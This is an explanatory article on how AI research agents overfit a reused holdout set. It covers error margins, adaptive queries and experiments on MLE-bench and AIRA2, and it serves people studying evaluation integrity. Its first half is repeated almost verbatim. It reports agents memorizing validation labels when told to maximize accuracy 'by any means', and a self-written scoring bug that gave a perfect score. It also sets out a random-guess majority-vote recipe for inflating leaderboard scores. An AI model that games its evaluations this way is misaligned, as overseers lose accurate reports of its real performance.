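# Limiting what research agents learn from a held-out test set: coarse scores, added noise and query budgets

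## What is a holdout set, and how does repeated scoring use it up?

A holdout set is a collection of labelled examples that the developer of a machine-learning system keeps out of training and uses afterwards to estimate how the system will do on new data. Developers need separate examples because a flexible model can overfit, which means it matches its training examples so closely, including their random quirks, that its accuracy on them overstates its accuracy on other data. A score on examples that had no influence on the model is an unbiased estimate of its population performance, the result it would get on unlimited new data from the same source.

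Textbooks tell the developer to take that score once. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, contrast this rule with ordinary practice, in which researchers return to the same benchmark for years and use the results to choose the next experiment. AI systems that run experiments on their own can do this thousands of times. The evaluator, the person or program that holds the labels and answers the submissions, can respond by revealing less. It can round the scores, add noise to them, answer only yes or no, or limit the number of answers it gives.

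### The research agent's loop

A research agent is an AI system that proposes changes to a model or program, runs experiments and uses the results to choose the next change. A well-known small example is Andrej Karpathy's AutoResearch. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how it edits a training script, trains for a fixed time (for example, five minutes on a graphics processor), and keeps the change if the score improves or undoes it if not. The agent then repeats the process, with no built-in stopping point. At five minutes a run, one processor completes 288 experiments a day, or about 2,000 a week.

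Compute-heavy tasks go more slowly. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Meta's research agent of the same name, estimates that an agent that waits for each run to finish gets through roughly 1 to 20 candidates a day on such tasks. Using eight processors in parallel gave about eight times the throughput.

A query is one submission of a candidate for scoring on the holdout set, and the transcript is the full record of the evaluator's answers. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that tests one hypothesis at a time against the current champion. The agent writes the motivation, the exact change and the result into a research log, which it reads before each new proposal, so by experiment 900 it has 899 earlier answers to draw on. The transcript can outlast a session, because an agent restarted with an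 empty memory still has those answers if it reads the old log.

### Training, development and holdout data

The agent fits its models on a training set. It may also have a development set of labelled examples, on which it can score its models as often as it likes. The evaluator keeps the holdout set. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with all three sets. The agent worked on Covertype, a public data set about forest cover, with 50,000 training examples and 20,000 development examples. The evaluator held another 2,000 or 10,000 examples, depending on the run, and reused them for 200 rounds of up to eight candidates each. The experiment used a further 50,000 examples, which took no part in the search, to estimate population performance, because measuring it exactly would require unlimited data.

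Terminology in this literature is inconsistent. Sun and colleagues use "evaluation set" for what Bertran and colleagues call the "validation set", and the "search" set in *AIRA2* has much the same role. It is safer to identify each set by what it is for and who sees the answers. *AIRA2* uses 80% of the labels for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search, and the last 10% for picking the winner afterwards. In *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026), the agent that investigates and proposes sees only training and cross-validation diagnostics, a reviewer agent accepts or rejects proposals based on validation scores, and the test set is used only once, at the end.

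Some systems do not hold out a separate test set. The basic loop of *MAGNET* (2026), an automated system for building specialist models, uses one evaluation set to find the model's failures, select the best version and decide when to stop. Its documentation warns that this risks adaptive overfitting and recommends a separate test set for final reporting, but acknowledges that a small proprietary data set may have no examples to spare for one.

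### Examples, scores, decisions

How much an agent learns from a query depends on what the query returns. At one extreme, the agent can read the holdout examples and their labels. Bertran and colleagues deliberately gave agents the validation samples and told them to maximize validation accuracy by any means. For several tasks, they also increased the benefit of memorizing by shrinking the set or corrupting labels. The agents trained on the samples, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data.

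That was a stress test, but labels can also leak by accident. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes two studies. In the first, which used Quran recitation data, the failure report sent to the agents after each run included the expected answers. A higher raw score could then come from either a better algorithm or memorized answers. For the second study, the experimenters removed the answers from the report and did the final scoring themselves, on recordings the agents had never worked with.

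A stricter evaluator returns only scores. In *AIRA2*, each candidate runs in a separate container, and the agent sees the resulting score but no labels. An even stricter evaluator returns only decisions. Under the rule of Sun and colleagues, the agent learns which candidate, if any, replaced the current system, but not by how much it won or on which examples. The agent may use its training and development data freely, but the holdout set can influence the next candidate only through the list of past decisions.

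The full answer key for 5,000 holdout examples with binary labels is 5,000 bits. An exact accuracy score is one of 5,001 possible values, so it carries at most a little over 12 bits, while a yes-or-no reply carries at most one. Most scores are far too predictable to carry that much, but at the maximum, a little over 400 exact scores could hold the entire answer key. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, cite a classical result that the number of accuracy queries needed to reconstruct all $n$ binary labels grows only as $n/\log n$, provided the submitter can choose its prediction on each example.

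### The margin of error for candidates fixed in advance

Scoring many candidates on one holdout set is little or no problem in itself. Suppose a candidate is fixed before the evaluator draws $n$ examples independently from the source. The candidate is right (1) or wrong (0) on each example, so its holdout accuracy is the average of $n$ independent numbers, each with an expected value equal to the candidate's population accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality, as stated in lecture notes from Northeastern University, bounds the probability that this average is at least $\varepsilon$ above its expected value by $\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$. The same bound holds for being at least $\varepsilon$ below, so the probability of an error of at least $\varepsilon$ in either direction is at most $2\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$.

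Now take $k$ candidates, all written down beforehand. The union bound is the elementary fact that the probability of at least one mishap is no greater than the sum of the probabilities of each. So the probability that any of the $k$ scores is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$2k\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2),$$

which is where Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, begin their analysis of competition leaderboards. Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for the margin gives

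$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 5,000 examples and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the margin is about 1.9 percentage points for one candidate, 3.3 for a thousand and 4.2 for a million. The margin depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a millionfold increase in candidates only a little more than doubles it. For a margin of 1.9 points with a million candidates, the evaluator would need about 24,000 examples.

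The bound holds for all million scores at once, so it holds for the highest of them. Picking the winner by its holdout score inflates that score, because the winner is chosen partly for its luck, but with 95% confidence the inflation is no more than 4.2 points. Statisticians have long dealt with this kind of inflation. Sun and colleagues point out that choosing the best of several candidates and testing repeatedly would cause errors even with fresh data in every round, and that standard corrections, which account for the number of tests, handle these errors.

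### Why the calculation fails for a research agent

Everything above rests on the candidates existing before the data, and a research agent's candidates do not. A candidate is adaptive if the agent chose it in the light of earlier answers from the same holdout set. Blum and Hardt write this as

$$f_t = \mathcal{A}(f_1, R_1, \ldots, f_{t-1}, R_{t-1}),$$

where $f_t$ is the candidate at step $t$, $R_t$ the answer to it, and $\mathcal{A}$ the procedure, whatever it may be, by which the submitter gets from the past to the next attempt. The answers $R$ depend on the holdout examples. So, from the second step on, do the candidates.

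Hoeffding's inequality does not apply when a candidate depends on the holdout set, because its results on the individual examples are no longer independent draws. In an extreme case, a program that contains a copy of the holdout labels and otherwise guesses scores 100% on the holdout set and, on a yes/no task with balanced labels, 50% everywhere else. For a candidate fixed in advance, the inequality puts the probability of a 50-point gap on 5,000 examples below $2e^{-2500}$, but for this program the gap is certain. Smith and Ullman (2025) make the general point in *Adaptive Data Analysis*, a set of university lecture slides, that the guarantees lapse once method and sample are correlated. A research agent has no copy of the labels, but each score it receives can reveal a little about them.

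The union bound still applies if it covers every candidate the agent might submit under every possible transcript, because that list is fixed in advance, given the training data and the agent's own random choices. If each of $k$ answers sends the agent down one of two paths, there are up to $2^k$ possible final candidates. The logarithm of $2^k$ is proportional to $k$, so the margin grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$ instead of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, which Feldman and colleagues call "an exponential loss in k". For a thousand queries on 5,000 examples, the margin rises from 3.3 points to about 26.

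Interest in this problem is fairly recent. Blum and Hardt were inspired by *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which is about how well one sample can support many adaptively chosen questions. The follow-up, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), warned that reusing a holdout set adaptively "can easily lead to overfitting to the holdout set itself". A margin of 26 points is only a weaker guarantee, and it leaves open whether anybody could get a score that wrong.

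### Skill from random guesses

Blum and Hardt showed that somebody could, and with very little effort. Their setting was the machine-learning competition, which Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) also uses to explain adaptivity to general readers: teams submit again and again and see each time how they did on a fixed holdout set. Take a task with yes/no labels and a participant who knows nothing about it. The participant

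1. writes $k$ lists of labels by tossing a coin for every entry;
2. submits each list and notes its score;
3. throws away every list that scored below 50%;
4. submits one last list, in which each label is the majority vote of the lists that remain.

This can be done by hand with five holdout examples whose true labels, unknown to the participant, are 1 0 1 1 0. Say the coin produces these six lists:

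| List | Guesses | Correct | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 0 0 1 1 | 3 of 5 | yes |
| B | 0 1 1 0 0 | 2 of 5 | no |
| C | 1 1 1 0 0 | 3 of 5 | yes |
| D | 0 0 0 0 1 | 1 of 5 | no |
| E | 0 0 1 1 1 | 3 of 5 | yes |
| F | 1 1 0 0 0 | 2 of 5 | no |
| Majority of A, C and E | 1 0 1 1 1 | 4 of 5 | |

A majority vote of three lists that are each 60% accurate is 80% accurate. Each list is right slightly more often than wrong, because the filter kept only lists like that, and their mistakes mostly fall on different examples, so the vote cancels most of them. (List D is the most informative of the six, because reversing every entry gives four right answers.) Suppose each list also had guesses for five examples outside the holdout set. The scores did not depend on those guesses, so after filtering they are still coin tosses, and their majority vote has an expected accuracy of 50%.

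A random list of $n$ guesses scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.7 points when $n$ is 5,000. The better half of these lists averages about 0.8 standard deviations above 50%, so a surviving list is right about any given holdout label with probability of roughly $0.5 + 0.4/\sqrt{n}$, here 50.6%. About $k/2$ lists survive and vote. Their combined lean towards the correct label grows in proportion to $k$, while the random scatter of the vote grows only as $\sqrt{k}$. The majority's advantage is therefore about $\sqrt{k}$ times that of one list, which makes it proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$ as long as $k$ is small compared with $n$.

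With the constants included, submitting a thousand random lists on 5,000 examples should yield a final submission that scores about 60%, and ten thousand lists should yield one that scores about 79%. True accuracy is 50% in both cases. For the same numbers of candidates fixed in advance, the margins were 3.3 and 3.6 points. I find it easy to overlook how little adaptivity this takes, since only the final submission depends on earlier scores. The random lists are all independent of the holdout labels, and their scores stay within the Hoeffding margin.

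## What is a holdout set, and how does repeated scoring use it up?

A holdout set is a collection of labelled examples that the developer of a machine-learning system keeps out of training and uses afterwards to estimate how the system will do on new data. The developer needs separate examples because a flexible model can overfit, matching even the accidental patterns in its training examples, so its accuracy on them overstates its accuracy on other data. A score on examples that had no influence on the model is an unbiased estimate of its population performance, the result it would get on unlimited new data from the same source.

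The textbook rule is to take that score only once. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, contrast this rule with ordinary practice, in which researchers return to the same benchmark for years and use the results to choose their next experiments. AI systems that run experiments on their own can do this thousands of times. The evaluator, the person or program that holds the labels and answers submissions, can reveal less by rounding scores, adding noise to them, answering only yes or no, or limiting the number of answers.

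### The research agent's loop

A research agent is an AI system that proposes changes to a model or program, runs experiments and uses the results to choose the next change. AutoResearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a small example. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes its loop. The agent edits a training script, trains for a fixed time, such as five minutes on a graphics processor, and reads the score. It keeps the change if the score improved, undoes it if not, and starts again. The loop has no stopping condition, so at five minutes a run, one processor can run 288 experiments a day, or about 2,000 a week.

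Agents test candidates more slowly on compute-heavy problems. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Meta's research agent of that name, estimates that an agent that waits for each run to finish tests roughly 1 to 20 candidates a day on these problems. Using eight processors in parallel increased throughput about eightfold.

A query is one submission of a candidate for scoring on the holdout set, and the transcript is the full record of the evaluator's answers. The transcript can outlast a session. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), the agent tests one hypothesis at a time against the current champion and records the motivation, the exact change and the result in a research log. It reads this log before proposing anything new, so it can draw on 899 earlier answers when it proposes experiment 900. Restarting the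 agent with an empty memory doesn't remove this information if the new copy reads the old log.

### Training, development and holdout data

The agent fits its models on a training set. It may also have a development set, labelled examples on which it can score as often as it likes. The holdout set stays with the evaluator. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used all three. The agent worked on Covertype, a public data set about forest cover, with 50,000 training examples and 20,000 development examples. The evaluator held another 2,000 or 10,000 examples, depending on the run, and reused them to score up to eight candidates in each of 200 rounds. The experimenters kept a further 50,000 examples out of the search and used them to estimate population performance.

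Papers use different names for these sets. Sun and colleagues write "evaluation set" where Bertran and colleagues write "validation set", and Meta's agent has a "search" set that serves much the same purpose. It is safer to ask what each set is for and who sees the answers. Hambardzumyan and colleagues use 80% of the labels for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search, and the last 10% for picking the final winner afterward. In *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026), the investigating agent sees only training and cross-validation diagnostics, a reviewer agent accepts or rejects changes based on validation scores, and the system uses the test set only once, at the end.

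Some systems don't keep a separate test set. The basic loop of *MAGNET* (2026), an automated system for building specialist models, uses the same evaluation set to find the model's failures, select the best version and decide when to stop. The paper warns that this risks adaptive overfitting and recommends a separate test set for final reporting, but notes that a small proprietary data set may not have enough data for one.

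### Examples, scores, decisions

How much an agent learns from a query depends on what the query returns. At one extreme, the agent can read the holdout examples and their labels. Bertran and colleagues deliberately gave agents the validation samples and told them to maximize validation accuracy by any means. For several tasks, they also shrank the set or corrupted labels to make memorizing more advantageous. The agents often trained on the samples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data.

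That was a stress test, but labels can also leak by accident. In the first of two studies in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), on Quran recitation data, the failure report printed the expected answers, so a higher raw score could reflect either a better algorithm or memorized answers. For the second study, the experimenters removed the answers from the report and scored the final programs themselves, on recordings outside the set the agents had optimized on.

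A stricter evaluator returns only scores. In Hambardzumyan and colleagues' design, each candidate runs in a separate container, and the agent sees the resulting score but no labels. An even stricter evaluator returns only decisions. Under Sun and colleagues' rule, the agent learns which candidate, if any, replaced the current system, but not by how much it won or on which examples. The agent can use its training and development data freely, but the holdout set can influence the next candidate only through the list of past decisions.

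Suppose a holdout set has 5,000 examples with yes/no labels, so the full answer key is 5,000 bits. An exact accuracy score is one of 5,001 possible values and carries at most a little over 12 bits, while a yes-or-no reply carries at most one. Most scores are far too predictable to reach these limits, but a little over 400 exact scores could in principle hold the entire answer key. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) cites a classical result that the number of accuracy queries needed to reconstruct all $n$ binary labels grows only as $n/\log n$, provided the submitter can choose its prediction on each example.

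### The margin of error for candidates fixed in advance

Scoring many candidates on one holdout set is not much of a problem in itself. Suppose a candidate is fixed before the evaluator draws $n$ examples independently from the source. The candidate gets each example right (1) or wrong (0), so its holdout accuracy is the average of $n$ independent numbers, each with an expected value equal to the candidate's population accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality, as given in lecture notes from Northeastern University, bounds the probability that this average is at least $\varepsilon$ above its expected value by $\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$. The same bound holds for errors below the expected value, so the probability of an error of at least $\varepsilon$ in either direction is at most $2\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$.

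Now take $k$ candidates, all written down beforehand. The union bound is the elementary fact that the probability of at least one mishap is no greater than the sum of the probabilities of each. So the probability that any of the $k$ scores is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$2k\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2),$$

which is where Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start their analysis of competition leaderboards. Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for the margin gives

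$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 5,000 examples and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the margin is about 1.9 percentage points for one candidate, 3.3 for a thousand and 4.2 for a million. The margin depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a millionfold increase a little more than doubles it. For a margin of 1.9 points with a million candidates, the evaluator would need about 24,000 examples.

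The bound holds for all million scores at once, including the highest. Picking the winner by its holdout score inflates that score, because the winner is chosen partly for its luck, but with 95% confidence the inflation is no more than 4.2 points. Statisticians have long dealt with this sort of inflation. Sun and colleagues point out that choosing the best of several candidates and testing repeatedly would cause errors even if every round had fresh data, and that standard corrections, which count the tests, account for these errors.

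### Why the calculation fails for a research agent

Everything above rests on the candidates existing before the data has any say in them, and most of a research agent's candidates do not. A candidate is adaptive if the agent chose it in the light of earlier answers from the same holdout set. Blum and Hardt write this as

$$f_t = \mathcal{A}(f_1, R_1, \ldots, f_{t-1}, R_{t-1}),$$

where $f_t$ is the candidate at step $t$, $R_t$ the answer to it, and $\mathcal{A}$ the procedure, whatever it may be, by which the submitter gets from the past to the next attempt. The answers depend on the holdout examples. So, from the second step on, do the candidates.

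Hoeffding's inequality no longer covers them. For example, a program that contains a copy of the holdout labels scores 100% on the holdout set, but only 50% on other data if it tosses a coin there. For a candidate fixed in advance, the inequality puts the probability of a 50-point gap on 5,000 examples below $2e^{-2500}$, but here the gap is certain. The inequality does not apply because whether the candidate is right on each example is no longer an independent draw. *Adaptive Data Analysis*, a university lecture by Smith and Ullman (2025), makes the general point that the guarantees lapse once method and sample are correlated. A research agent that sees only scores has no copy of the labels, but each score can reveal a little about them.

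The union bound can still be applied if it covers every candidate the agent might submit under every possible transcript, a list that is fixed in advance given the training data and the agent's own random choices. If each of $k$ answers sends the agent down one of two paths, the list has up to $2^k$ final candidates. The margin depends on the logarithm of that number, which is proportional to $k$, so it grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$ instead of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. Feldman and colleagues call this "an exponential loss in k". For a thousand queries on 5,000 examples, the margin rises from 3.3 points to about 26.

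Blum and Hardt took inspiration from *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which studied how well one sample can support many adaptively chosen questions. A companion paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), said that adaptive reuse "can easily lead to overfitting to the holdout set itself". But a margin of 26 points is only a weaker guarantee and doesn't show whether anyone could actually get a score that wrong.

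### Skill from random guesses

Somebody could, and with very little effort. Blum and Hardt demonstrated it for machine-learning competitions, which Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) also uses to explain adaptivity to general readers: teams submit again and again and see each time how they did on a fixed holdout set. Take a task with yes/no labels and a participant who knows nothing about it. The participant

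1. writes $k$ lists of labels by tossing a coin for every entry;
2. submits each list and notes its score;
3. throws away every list that scored below 50%;
4. submits one last list, in which each label is the majority vote of the lists that remain.

Five holdout examples are enough to go through this by hand. Their true labels, unknown to the participant, are 1 0 1 1 0, and the coin produces these six lists:

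| List | Guesses | Correct | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 0 0 1 1 | 3 of 5 | yes |
| B | 0 1 1 0 0 | 2 of 5 | no |
| C | 1 1 1 0 0 | 3 of 5 | yes |
| D | 0 0 0 0 1 | 1 of 5 | no |
| E | 0 0 1 1 1 | 3 of 5 | yes |
| F | 1 1 0 0 0 | 2 of 5 | no |
| Majority of A, C and E | 1 0 1 1 1 | 4 of 5 | |

A majority vote of the three lists with 60% accuracy reaches 80%. Each of the three is right slightly more often than wrong, because the filter removed lists that weren't, and their mistakes mostly fall on different examples, so the vote cancels them. List D is the most informative of the six, since reversing every entry gives four correct answers. Suppose each list also contained random guesses for five examples outside the holdout set. The scores didn't depend on those guesses, so filtering by score would not make them more accurate, and their majority vote would have an expected accuracy of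 50%.

The majority vote's advantage over chance grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of random lists scored and $n$ is the number of holdout labels, until it gets large enough to flatten out. A random list scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.7 points when $n$ is 5,000. The better half of the lists average about 0.8 standard deviations above 50%, so a list from that half is right about any given holdout label with probability of roughly $0.5 + 0.4/\sqrt{n}$, here 50.6%. About $k/2$ lists are kept for the vote. Their expected margin for the correct label grows in proportion to $k$, but the random scatter of the vote grows only as $\sqrt{k}$, so the majority's advantage grows as $\sqrt{k}$ times the advantage of one list.

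With the constants included, a thousand random lists on 5,000 examples should yield a final submission that scores about 60%, and ten thousand lists should yield one that scores about 79%. True accuracy is 50% in both cases. For the same numbers of candidates fixed in advance, the Hoeffding margins are 3.3 and 3.6 points. Reaching 60% or 79% takes very little adaptivity, because only the final submission depends on earlier answers. The random lists are all independent of the holdout labels, and their scores stay within the Hoeffding margin.

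Blum and Hardt prove that the bias reaches the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$ with probability two thirds, even if every reported score is off by as much as $1/\sqrt{n}$. On 5,000 examples that is 1.4 points, so rounding scores to the nearest whole percent does not prevent it. They also ran a simulation with 12,000 labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000, and rounded scores to five decimals as the competition host Kaggle did. The final submission looked better and better on the leaderboard as the number of submissions grew, while its accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance. (The Ladder, the leaderboard rule that gives the paper its name, showed only a small bias against a version of the attack adapted to it.)

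The coin-tossing recipe also works when a research agent submits programs for the evaluator to run, as it normally does. A program can hash each input into an arbitrary label, and the majority vote of several such programs is itself a program, so the agent never needs to see the holdout inputs. Feldman and colleagues note that a refined version of the recipe produces something close to the result of ordinary methods for combining models. An agent that averages the candidates that scored best on the holdout set is doing much the same thing, but starting from models that are better than random labels.

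How much real agents overfit through repeated scoring has to be measured, but there are reasons to expect less than the worst case. Yes/no labels are the easiest to exploit. Feldman and colleagues show that with $m$ possible classes, the worst-case bias after $k$ queries on $n$ test examples is at most of order $\sqrt{k/(nm)}$, up to logarithmic factors and for $k$ below roughly $n/m$. They also attacked ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark with 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images, starting from the predictions of a model that already worked well. Their best attempt overfitted by about 3% after 5,000 queries, and they doubt that a well-meaning practitioner would stumble on such an attack. That argument is weaker for an automated search that tries thousands of variants and keeps whatever raises the score.

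Repeated scoring takes away the agent's independent check, but it leaves the holdout examples intact. Their labels are as correct as before, and a developer whose candidates don't depend on the transcript could use the set as if it were new. The evaluator could have fully preserved the agent's check by returning nothing until the search was over. The margin of error for a million candidates would then have been 4.2 points, but the agent would have had to search using only its development data. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) treats held-out results as feedback inside the loop once they guide a later revision, and requires a fresh held-out evaluation of that revision. Any answer that helps the agent choose a better next candidate does so by changing what the agent submits, which makes the submission depend on the holdout set.

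## Do research agents overfit when they see full scores?

Unlike the coin-tossing participant, who aims only for a high score, a research agent is trying to build a good model and uses the scores as a guide, so only experiments can show how much it overfits. Two of the most detailed experiments use OpenAI's MLE-bench, a collection of 75 past Kaggle competitions. The agent writes and trains a model for each competition, and earns a bronze, silver or gold medal if its model would have placed high enough on the leaderboard.

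### What agents lose by trusting validation scores

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, ran four agents on 22 mostly easier MLE-bench tasks and gave each attempt one graphics processor and 24 hours. Each agent builds a collection of candidate programs, uses their validation scores to decide which to work on next, and submits the one with the highest validation score. The best of the four agents won a medal in 47% of its attempts.

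To see how the agents would have done with perfect final selection, the experimenters then left the search unchanged but submitted the candidate with the highest test score. This raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent. They also ran a version in which test scores guided the search. Compared with ordinary practice, that added 9.4 points for an agent using Monte Carlo tree search, 12.4 for an evolutionary agent, and 15 and 16.6 for two greedy agents, which always work on the current best candidate.

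Using test scores only for the final choice closed the whole gap for the tree-search and evolutionary agents, and more than 60% of it for the greedy agents. So the searches had mostly found good candidates already, but choosing by validation score missed them. Submitting the three candidates with the highest validation scores and counting the best result improved performance by about 10%, although identifying the best of the three still requires the test set.

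The gap also widened with time. Over 24 hours, the validation results of AIDE, the leading earlier agent, kept improving while its test results levelled off and then fell slightly. In 90-hour runs, the tree-search agent began to get worse after about 50 hours, and one of the greedy agents reached a medal rate of about 53% before it declined too. Validation results kept rising throughout, and Toledo and colleagues call this divergence overfitting.

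Each candidate program reported its own validation score, with no evaluator holding out a separate test set, so "overfitting" may be the wrong name for the problem. The program computed its score by five-fold cross-validation, which meant dividing the training data into five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth, and averaging the results over all five choices of the test part. The agent wrote this code, so a high score could reflect a good model, a lucky division of the data or a bug.

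Choosing by test score would win extra medals even without overfitting. Suppose an agent writes 100 candidates without seeing any scores, and all have a population accuracy of exactly 80%. On 1,000 test examples, their scores have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and if their errors are independent, the highest will be around 83%. The candidate with the best validation score has an expected test score of 80%, so picking by test score gains about 3 points of accuracy through luck on the test set. Some of the 9 to 13 points must be luck of this kind, which no legitimate selection method could recover.

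### Noise or overfitting?

Several of the same researchers studied the question again with AIRA2, whose evaluator does all the scoring on hidden labels, using one fixed tenth of the data for the search and another for the final choice. To measure the effect of this protocol, Hambardzumyan and colleagues also tested AIRA2 without it, letting the agents again report their own scores on their own splits. Both versions ran on 30 MLE-bench competitions, mostly of medium difficulty, for 72 hours on eight processors, with three runs per competition. The results below are percentile ranks, the percentage of other leaderboard entrants the agent would have beaten.

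| Scoring | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator scores all candidates on fixed, hidden data | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents report their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

The standard errors of the individual results are between 3.4 and 4.3 points. The paper's text puts the benefit at 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, which does not match its table, but the benefit is large either way. The paper says the agents that report their own scores peak early and then decline. The table shows only a stall between 24 and 72 hours, when their percentile rank fell by half a point, well within the error, and their medal rate went from 46.5% to 47.5%.

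The main evidence against overfitting comes from the version with the protocol in place. Test results improved throughout the search, even when the search-set score decided the winner. If the agent had been fitting its candidates to the search set, those results should have grown steadily worse, and choosing by the other tenth, which had no part in the search, should have done clearly better. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe the difference between the two ways of choosing as marginal. After 24 hours, the submitted candidate was about 4 percentile points below the one with the best test score, and after 72 hours the gap was slightly smaller. They conclude that the earlier trouble came from noisy evaluation.

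In one of their examples, the noise made the score meaningless. The competition was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. An agent's program stored the correct outcomes as text but set the scoring function to expect the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned a perfect error of 0.0, whatever the model predicted. A search that relies on this score will always keep the program as its best candidate, because no other program can have an error below zero.

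Noise can also make an agent's submissions worse over time. A search keeps the candidate with the highest score so far. If some scores are much less reliable than others, a longer search is more likely to produce a large overestimate, and the candidate with that score replaces a better one. Agents that write their own scoring code produce this mix of reliable and unreliable scores.

The noise explanation fits these results well, but removing the protocol changed the splits, the scoring code, the secrecy of the labels and the final selection at once, so the 15 to 20 points cannot be attributed to any one of them. The comparison between the two ways of choosing a winner is also limited, because both choose from the same pool of candidates, all of which were produced using feedback from the search set. The comparison can show that a winner's score is inflated, but not whether the search focused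 on quirks of the search set and so never produced better candidates.

The number of queries was also modest on the harder tasks. An agent that tests 1 to 20 candidates a day on each processor would test 24 to 480 on eight processors over three days. Hambardzumyan and colleagues do not rule out that true overfitting could become a problem when agents have more compute.

If noise is the problem, the evaluator should make the scores more accurate. It can do the scoring itself, use more examples, average several training runs, or rescore the leading candidates on separate data. The agent can keep seeing full scores. Rounding them or adding random noise would make it even harder for the agent to tell good candidates from lucky ones.

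Once an agent has overfitted its candidates to the test examples, repeating the measurement on those examples doesn't help, so the evaluator has to reveal less about the data or replace it. Using one fixed split for everybody removes a source of noise but can increase the risk of overfitting, because all the agent's feedback then comes from the same examples.

### Overtuning without feedback

Research on hyperparameter optimization, the search for good settings of a learning method (its learning rate, for example), offers a way to separate the two effects. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, study what happens to the incumbent, the setting with the lowest validation error so far. They define overtuning at step $t$ as

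$$\text{test}(\lambda^*_t) - \min_{t' \le t} \text{test}(\lambda^*_{t'}),$$

where $\lambda^*_t$ is the incumbent at that step and "test" is its true error on new data. It is the amount by which the current incumbent is worse than the best incumbent the search has already had.

Suppose the first setting has a true error of 20%, a later incumbent has 15%, and the final one has 16% despite a lower validation error. Overtuning is the 1-point rise from 15% to 16%. Dividing it by the 5-point improvement from 20% to 15% gives a relative overtuning of 0.2, so the search lost a fifth of its progress. A value above 1 means the final setting is worse than the first one tried.

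Overtuning differs from meta-overfitting, which is Schneider and colleagues' term for the gap between validation and test error. Overtuning requires such a gap, but a gap can exist without overtuning. If validation error is 3 points below test error for every setting, the ranking is still right and the search still picks the best setting.

They measured overtuning in published records from seven large studies. In 38.5% of runs, tuning improved test performance by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. They left these runs out because the improvement was too small for a meaningful ratio. Of the rest, about 60% had no overtuning and about 10% had a relative overtuning above 1. One study had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half the runs had some and over 15% had a severe case.

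All of these searches chose settings at random or from a fixed grid, so the candidates were in effect fixed in advance. One run in ten still ended with a worse setting than it started with, purely because it picked the best of many noisy scores. An evaluator that compares several candidates in each round runs the same risk of a false promotion, which means replacing the current system with one that is no better.

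Schneider and colleagues report that Schröder and colleagues (2025) compared random search, which ignores earlier scores, with Bayesian optimization, which uses them to choose the next setting, on 64 data sets. Bayesian optimization produced a larger gap between validation and test results, and the part of the gap due to adaptivity grew with the number of iterations. Larger validation sets reduced the part that comes from picking the best score, but the adaptive part could persist. Bayesian optimization still did slightly better on the test data, because the scores it adapted to also contained real information. An earlier study by Fabris and Freitas (2019), on 17 data sets, found no significant link between the number of iterations and the gap.

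A study of 118 data sets by Lévesque (2018) fits poorly with AIRA2's design. Drawing new splits during the search improved performance on new data, while reserving extra data for the final choice made it worse. The results probably differ because ordinary tuning software scores every setting with the same correct code, so a new split adds only random variation. In the AIRA2 experiment, the agents that reported their own scores had both new splits and unreliable scoring code, so external scoring may explain more of AIRA2's improvement than the fixed split does. Reserving data for the final choice also leaves less for training, which matters most when the data set is small.

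### Agents ranked on hidden tests

Agents have more freedom in *AutoResearchExam*, a benchmark that Bespoke Labs published in September 2026. It gives them 24 hours on each of 29 machine-learning research tasks and lets them submit as often as they like. After every submission, the agent sees its validation score and the time remaining. When a submission sets a new validation record, the evaluator, which runs in a separate container, also scores it on a hidden test. The ranking uses the hidden-test result averaged over the 24 hours, so early improvements count for more.

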